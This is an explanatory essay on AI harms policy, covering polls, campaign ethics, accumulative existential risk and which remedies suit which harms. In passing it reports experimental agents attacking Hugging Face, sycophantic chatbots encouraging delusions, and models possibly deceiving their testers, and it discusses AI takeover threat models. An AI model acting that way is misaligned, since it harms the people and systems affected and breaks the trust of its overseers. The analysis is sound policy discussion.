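Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each subject, one version described the systems in human terms and the other avoided doing so. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

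The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including how much responsibility people gave developers for harm. This is some evidence against the worry that the word "decided" leads readers to excuse a company. But the articles explained how ordinary systems work, and a news story about a model that "went rogue", or years of such stories, might have a different effect.

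The remaining group of 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One extract compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. They did not seem to hold developers or users more responsible for harm. The results on losing control of AI, the topic closest to the articles, were inconclusive.

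The change in views about society is convincing, because people answered the same question before and after reading. The result on safety testing is weaker. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it the second time, and always in the same order, so the questions could have caused some of the fall in confidence. If the fall is real, it could be a problem for campaigners, because someone who has just read that AI may be too dangerous to control may see little point in a law that requires companies to test it.

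### Did the warnings of September 2026 make AI a bigger issue?

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay found that many Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that concern was growing fast and that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

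Not every measure rose. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September held that view. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May, four months before the warnings. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the lower figure does not mean that people had become less worried, but it gives no sign of a sudden increase either.

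Worry also differs from salience, which is how highly people rank an issue relative to others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Congressional staff seem to have noticed. In a survey that spring, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues. A legislator who believes this has little reason to fear losing votes at the next election by ignoring the subject.

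In October, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%), according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figure in an earlier poll was 6%, but the two aren't directly comparable because voters in that poll could name only two issues, while people in October could name many. To find out whether the warnings changed anything, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before and after them. Even then, it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the attack on Hugging Face and the campaigns against data centers.

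Data centers may have made AI more concrete for many voters. EconoTimes reports that 72% of people in the Quinnipiac poll opposed building one in their community, and that 30% of voters in a Gallup poll called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. The Seismic test did not include data centers, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the jobs theme.

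Other polls are broadly consistent with Seismic's ranking. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development and 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

Warnings about losing control of AI can be popular when they don't mention extinction. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, though they did not have to choose between the two. Still, a campaigner who worries about superintelligence might do better to talk about human control than about extinction.

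### Is it honest to lead with a harm you fear less?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already recognise, then using their support to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Choosing a subject that interests your audience isn't dishonest. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about getting breathless on the stairs, even though she is more worried about cancer, because both dangers are real and either is a good reason to quit.

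A campaign becomes misleading when people would have acted differently if they had known its main purpose. Suppose a mother gives $50 to a group that says it protects children from chatbots. The organisers mainly fear extinction, and a year later they move all the group's money to a campaign about superintelligence. They may never have told her anything false, but she has good reason to feel used. The same would be true if a group that mainly cared about discrimination raised money by warning of human extinction.

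Campaigners can also mislead people about how common a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge this by how easily they can think of an example, so Adam Raine's death may lead them to overestimate how common such deaths are. They then say that vivid stories of present harm are relevant to making AI a bigger issue, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that benefits from this mistake ought to correct it, for instance by saying that OpenAI disputes the family's account and that nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

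Most of the problem disappears if a group states all its aims where supporters will see them. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, but few parents will read the paper. Openness is also prudent. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that opponents could dismiss a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic. That accusation would do more damage if the organisers had hidden their main reason for running the campaign.

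### Age limits for chatbots

Suppose a legislature is considering a law to bar anyone under 18 from open-ended conversations with chatbots, as Character.AI did with its characters in 2025. Parents would probably like it, since 69% of parents in Seismic's polling in five countries worried about their children having a romantic relationship with an AI.

The law could protect some children if companies could check ages reliably. It would do nothing for adults whose delusions a chatbot encourages, and it would take a useful source of advice away from some teenagers. A campaigner who supports the law for the children's sake has a reason to find out whether it helps them, and to change her mind if it doesn't. If she sees it mainly as a first step towards controlling superintelligence, she may not check carefully. This is a more serious objection than the one about her motives, because children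 could end up with a bad law.

The law would also do almost nothing about extinction. A company could check every user's age and still build agents that it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves give age restrictions as an example of a "shallow" measure at which a campaign might stall. They would prefer the same public concern to lead to broader rules:

| Measure | Possible benefit for children | Possible effect on the risk of losing control |
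|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Keeps some of them away from harmful conversations | Almost none |
| Tests before release | Find flattery or bad replies about suicide | Find dangerous abilities, if the law requires tests for them |
| Independent audits | Check whether safeguards for users work | Check how the company contains experimental systems |
| Liability | Gives families a way to claim damages | Makes companies more careful, but is useless after an extinction |
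| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff reveal ignored warnings about users | Helps staff reveal ignored warnings about powerful models |

The broader measures would not automatically reduce both dangers. A test for flattery will not reveal whether an agent can break into another company's computers. Legislators would have to require a separate test for that, and campaigners could hardly explain why it was needed without talking about losing control of AI.

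Someone who mainly fears extinction can still support the age limit if she thinks it would help children. If the alternative is no AI law at all, she loses little by doing so. But if the legislature has time for only one AI bill that year and a good testing bill is also available, the age limit could set back the cause she cares about most.

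## Can one critique cover both present harms and catastrophe?

When a legislature has time for only one AI bill, campaigners have to choose between harms. Some critics think the choice between present harms and catastrophe is less sharp than it seems, because present harms could add up to a catastrophe or because both have the same source. Others want the researchers who study each to work as one field. If these critics are right, people who worry about chatbots and people who worry about extinction could often campaign together.

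### How small harms might add up

Most stories about AI and extinction involve one terrible event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly wipes out humanity or does irreparable damage. She thinks philosophers have neglected "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Climate change is similar, since billions of car journeys add up to serious harm even though each one matters little.

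She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make them distrust anyone who tries to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

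This is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of it is. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a similar argument easier to check by splitting it into three claims: that AI will cause several harms, that the harms will make each other much worse, and that the result will destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that no single company or government dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds a machine with an insatiable goal, so a reader who finds the King Midas story far-fetched can still take his argument seriously.

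Bales expects the harms to interact mainly because some of them would damage society's ability to deal with the rest. His paper suggests several routes to catastrophe. One of them goes from lost jobs to permanent dictatorship:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI takes over work, so wages fall or unemployment rises, and more income goes to people who own capital | Mixed. Economists have described how this could happen, but new kinds of work might make up for the losses |
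| Inequality leads to unrest and weakens governments | Some, from history. None of it concerns AI |
| Weakened governments cope badly with other AI harms, such as cyberattacks | Fairly good, from other emergencies. At its peaks, Covid left Britain's health services with little spare capacity |
| A small group uses AI for surveillance and warfare to take control | Weak. Some police forces have used surveillance technology to identify protesters, but that is a long way from taking over a country |
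| The group keeps control permanently | None. Many dictatorships have seemed secure and then fallen |

The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the chain, and Bales accepts that any argument about the final stage is speculative. Long chains are also less likely than they sound. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each of the five links had, for example, a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. By Price's standard that is still far too high to ignore, and other chains could lead to the same outcome.

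A chain that started with election deepfakes would be weak at the first step because, as Bales notes, disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. He thinks this could change.

He also connects the gradual route with the sudden one. If a few powerful people had already handed their armies and companies over to AI systems, those systems would have much less left to seize. He mentions a theory that the Spanish found parts of South America easier to conquer than North America because one ruler held most of the power there, so an invader could take it in a single strike.

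One harm can also make others less severe. Grok's sexual images embarrassed the EU into banning a whole class of AI systems, and the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade several company heads to support a slowdown. Bales knows that accidents can lead to better rules, but he leaves such effects aside because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable, but it means his paper can't show that the bad interactions would outweigh the good ones.

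Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the world is far more connected now, citing Covid, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Countries did recover from the disruption Covid caused.

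Even if the argument works, it covers only some present harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Manipulation and distrust clearly fit her account, but a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl does not. The girl's family also would not want to hear that her case matters because it might help to bring down civilisation. A critic who links present harms to catastrophe in this way risks treating them as important only when they contribute to it.

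### Competition, power and accountability

Harms that never combine could still have the same source. The subtitle of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* (September 2026) makes this case. It says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why we are letting "ruthless private companies" shape the human future. A reader can share this complaint without having any opinion about superintelligence.

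A 2023 essay in TIME had made a similar case, arguing that present harms and extinction have common root causes, though it admitted that dealing with them sometimes takes different work. Private companies decide which risks are acceptable because they control the computing power and the data. The people most affected by automated welfare systems, for example, had little say in the decision to automate them. Robinson interviewed the journalist Garrison Lovely for Current Affairs in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, and Lovely likewise thinks self-regulation by companies is not enough.

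The shared source might be competition between companies, the concentration of power, or weak accountability, but these don't explain the four harms equally well. Competition explains well why a company would build agents it can't control, or release a flattering chatbot before testing it for flattery. But nudify apps would make money from abuse even without competitors, and competition has almost nothing to do with the magician who faked President Biden's voice.

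Weak accountability fits more of the cases. The sellers of nudify apps rarely face any penalty, and a voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has nobody to complain to. But weak accountability also helps explain unsafe food and reckless banks. The broader a cause is, the less it helps us decide what to do next, and people who campaign against unaccountable power in general may never ask for a specific test of a particular product.

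In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders tried to be more precise in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They count a chatbot's tendency to mix up facts as a technological problem, and they treat who benefits from AI and who pays for its electricity as questions about incentives in a capitalist system. They give the example of an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The same technology could let her spend more time with her patients, or let her managers give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

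Sycophancy shows how hard it is to separate technological problems from commercial ones. Schneier and Sanders list it as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please people. That choice is partly commercial.

They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. They also want higher taxes on profits, strong antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty for companies to serve more than their majority shareholders. They praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. Apertus shows that a model need not come from a for-profit company, and its developers have less reason to keep people talking to it.

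The argument is weaker on catastrophe. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that some abilities are dangerous whoever has them. If a free model can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether its developer wanted a profit. The commenter was surprised by Schneier's view because Schneier had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The objection seems right. The Soviet state owned the nuclear plant at Chernobyl, and the reactor still exploded. Public ownership could remove shareholder pressure, but a government racing another might take the same risks.

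Some critics go further than Schneier and Sanders and blame capitalism as a whole. The standfirst of Roy's *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026) calls AI "capitalism's final destination". That might persuade people who already dislike capitalism. But a legislator who likes markets might still vote to make chatbot companies test their products, and critics could lose her vote if they ask her to reject the whole economic system first.

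### How separate are the two fields?

Researchers could also join the subjects by changing how they organise their work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On their definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. The definition needs an argument because many researchers and organisations, whom they quote, use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause.

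They ask which definition would be most useful, judging each by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm. The second test matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts. If people who study discrimination don't count as safety researchers, they may not be invited to government meetings about AI safety.

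Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions to include both groups, which seems sensible whatever we call them. But their definition leaves out some of what ethics researchers care about most. They accept that many questions about power, legitimacy and justice are not really about reducing harm. If a computer rejects a woman's loan application, she may deserve an explanation even if it changes nothing for her or anyone else. If her case has to compete for funding on how much harm it would reduce, it may come last.

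Roytburg and Miller provide the best data on how far apart the two groups are. They searched 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they had a language model check them, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 9.5% of the papers contained terms from both lists, but 51% of repeat authors had used the vocabulary of both groups.

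They then looked at who had written papers together, counting only people with at least two relevant papers. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The published percentages are consistent only if this figure leaves out every collaboration involving a mixed author (the 51%), so it describes only people who stick to one vocabulary. If these people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within their own field, so 83.1% still shows a strong preference.

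Two of the other results are less striking than they look:

- The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, where a route is a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the fact that a few people write papers with almost everybody.
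- Within five steps along such a chain, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other in five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague.

The study shows a social divide, but it can't show that the two groups ignore each other's ideas, because people can also learn from papers by researchers they have never written with.

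Roytburg and Miller suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers should share methods. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine what happens inside a model, which ethics researchers could use to check whether hiring software relies on an applicant's race. Ethics researchers have experience involving the public in design, which could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow. This kind of exchange doesn't require anyone to agree about extinction. Roytburg and Miller also propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. These would be harder to get right, because researchers may choose a co-author from another field just to qualify.

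### Same cause, different remedies

AI's harms may share a source but need different remedies. A car engine, for example, produces both smog-forming gases and carbon dioxide, and a catalytic converter removes much of the smog-forming gases but does nothing about the carbon dioxide. Kasirzadeh herself thinks that sudden and gradual existential risks need to be governed differently. She wants central control of advanced AI, like the international system for nuclear weapons, to prevent a sudden disaster. To catch a gradual one, she wants many separate bodies to watch their own parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for signs of a crisis.

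Some remedies also conflict. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) and *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) warn that rules against future rogue systems could strengthen the companies that already lead the industry. A critic who blames both concentrated power and reckless development may have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

Open models create the opposite problem. They give people an alternative to a few big American companies, and Schneier and Sanders approve of China's smaller, cheaper models. But once a developer releases an image model for anyone to download, it can't stop a stranger from removing the safeguards and using the model to make fake nude images of real people.

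### Which harms would three policies reduce?

Some people favour liability for makers, tests before release or a pause in development, which they think would make AI companies more careful. Here a pause means companies stop building more capable models but can keep selling existing ones. The table gives rough judgements of each policy's likely effects.

| Harm | Liability for makers | Tests before release | Pause in development |
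|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A little, through lawsuits over smaller accidents | Some, if the tests can detect the danger | Possibly a lot, if other countries join |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Probably a lot | Probably a lot | Very little |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | A lot for large companies, little for anonymous sites | A lot for general image tools, little for nudify apps | Very little |
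| Election manipulation | Very little | Some for wrong answers about voting, little for deepfakes | A little, by delaying more persuasive models |

Liability works best when a victim can identify the company and show what it did. A family with a chat log may be able to do both, though they still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A woman can sue a large company whose tool undressed her in a photo, but she may never find the owner of a small nudify site. Suing over an election is much harder because nobody can show which votes a deepfake changed.

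The threat of damages also stops growing once they exceed what a company owns. A company worth $10 billion loses no more from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $10 billion. So liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, even those whose survivors could sue. It could still help by making companies pay for smaller accidents, such as an attack by an experimental agent, before a larger one happens.

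Tests come closest to covering all four harms, though each harm needs a different test. For example, someone testing an image tool might ask it to undress a stranger. But testing won't improve an app whose purpose is to make fake nudes, so the law has to ban it.

Tests are least reliable for the largest danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that many researchers doubt that watching a model's behaviour will be enough, partly because a model might deceive the people testing it. A law that covers only released models can also apply too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an experiment, so preventing the attack would have required a rule that covers how companies use models internally.

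A pause is the most direct response to the fear of losing control of AI, because it would keep the feared systems from being built. Schneier and Sanders consider pauses misguided and say China's success with open models shows that promising to scale back is futile. Their example is good evidence against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker evidence against an agreement that included China, which is what Amodei eventually wants. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei and other company heads may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

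A pause would do little about the other harms, because existing tools can already cause them. Nudify sites, for example, could keep operating. A badly written pause could make things worse. OpenAI's newer model gave better replies than the old one in difficult conversations about suicide, and a ban on all further training would have kept the old one in use. An exception for safety improvements would solve this, but someone would have to check that companies weren't using the exception to make their models more powerful.

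A coalition could support both liability and tests without agreeing on which harm is worst. A pause would be harder to agree on, because it would do almost nothing for the people represented by campaigners against sexual deepfakes. Those campaigners could reasonably ask for something in return for their support, such as a ban on nudify apps in the same bill.
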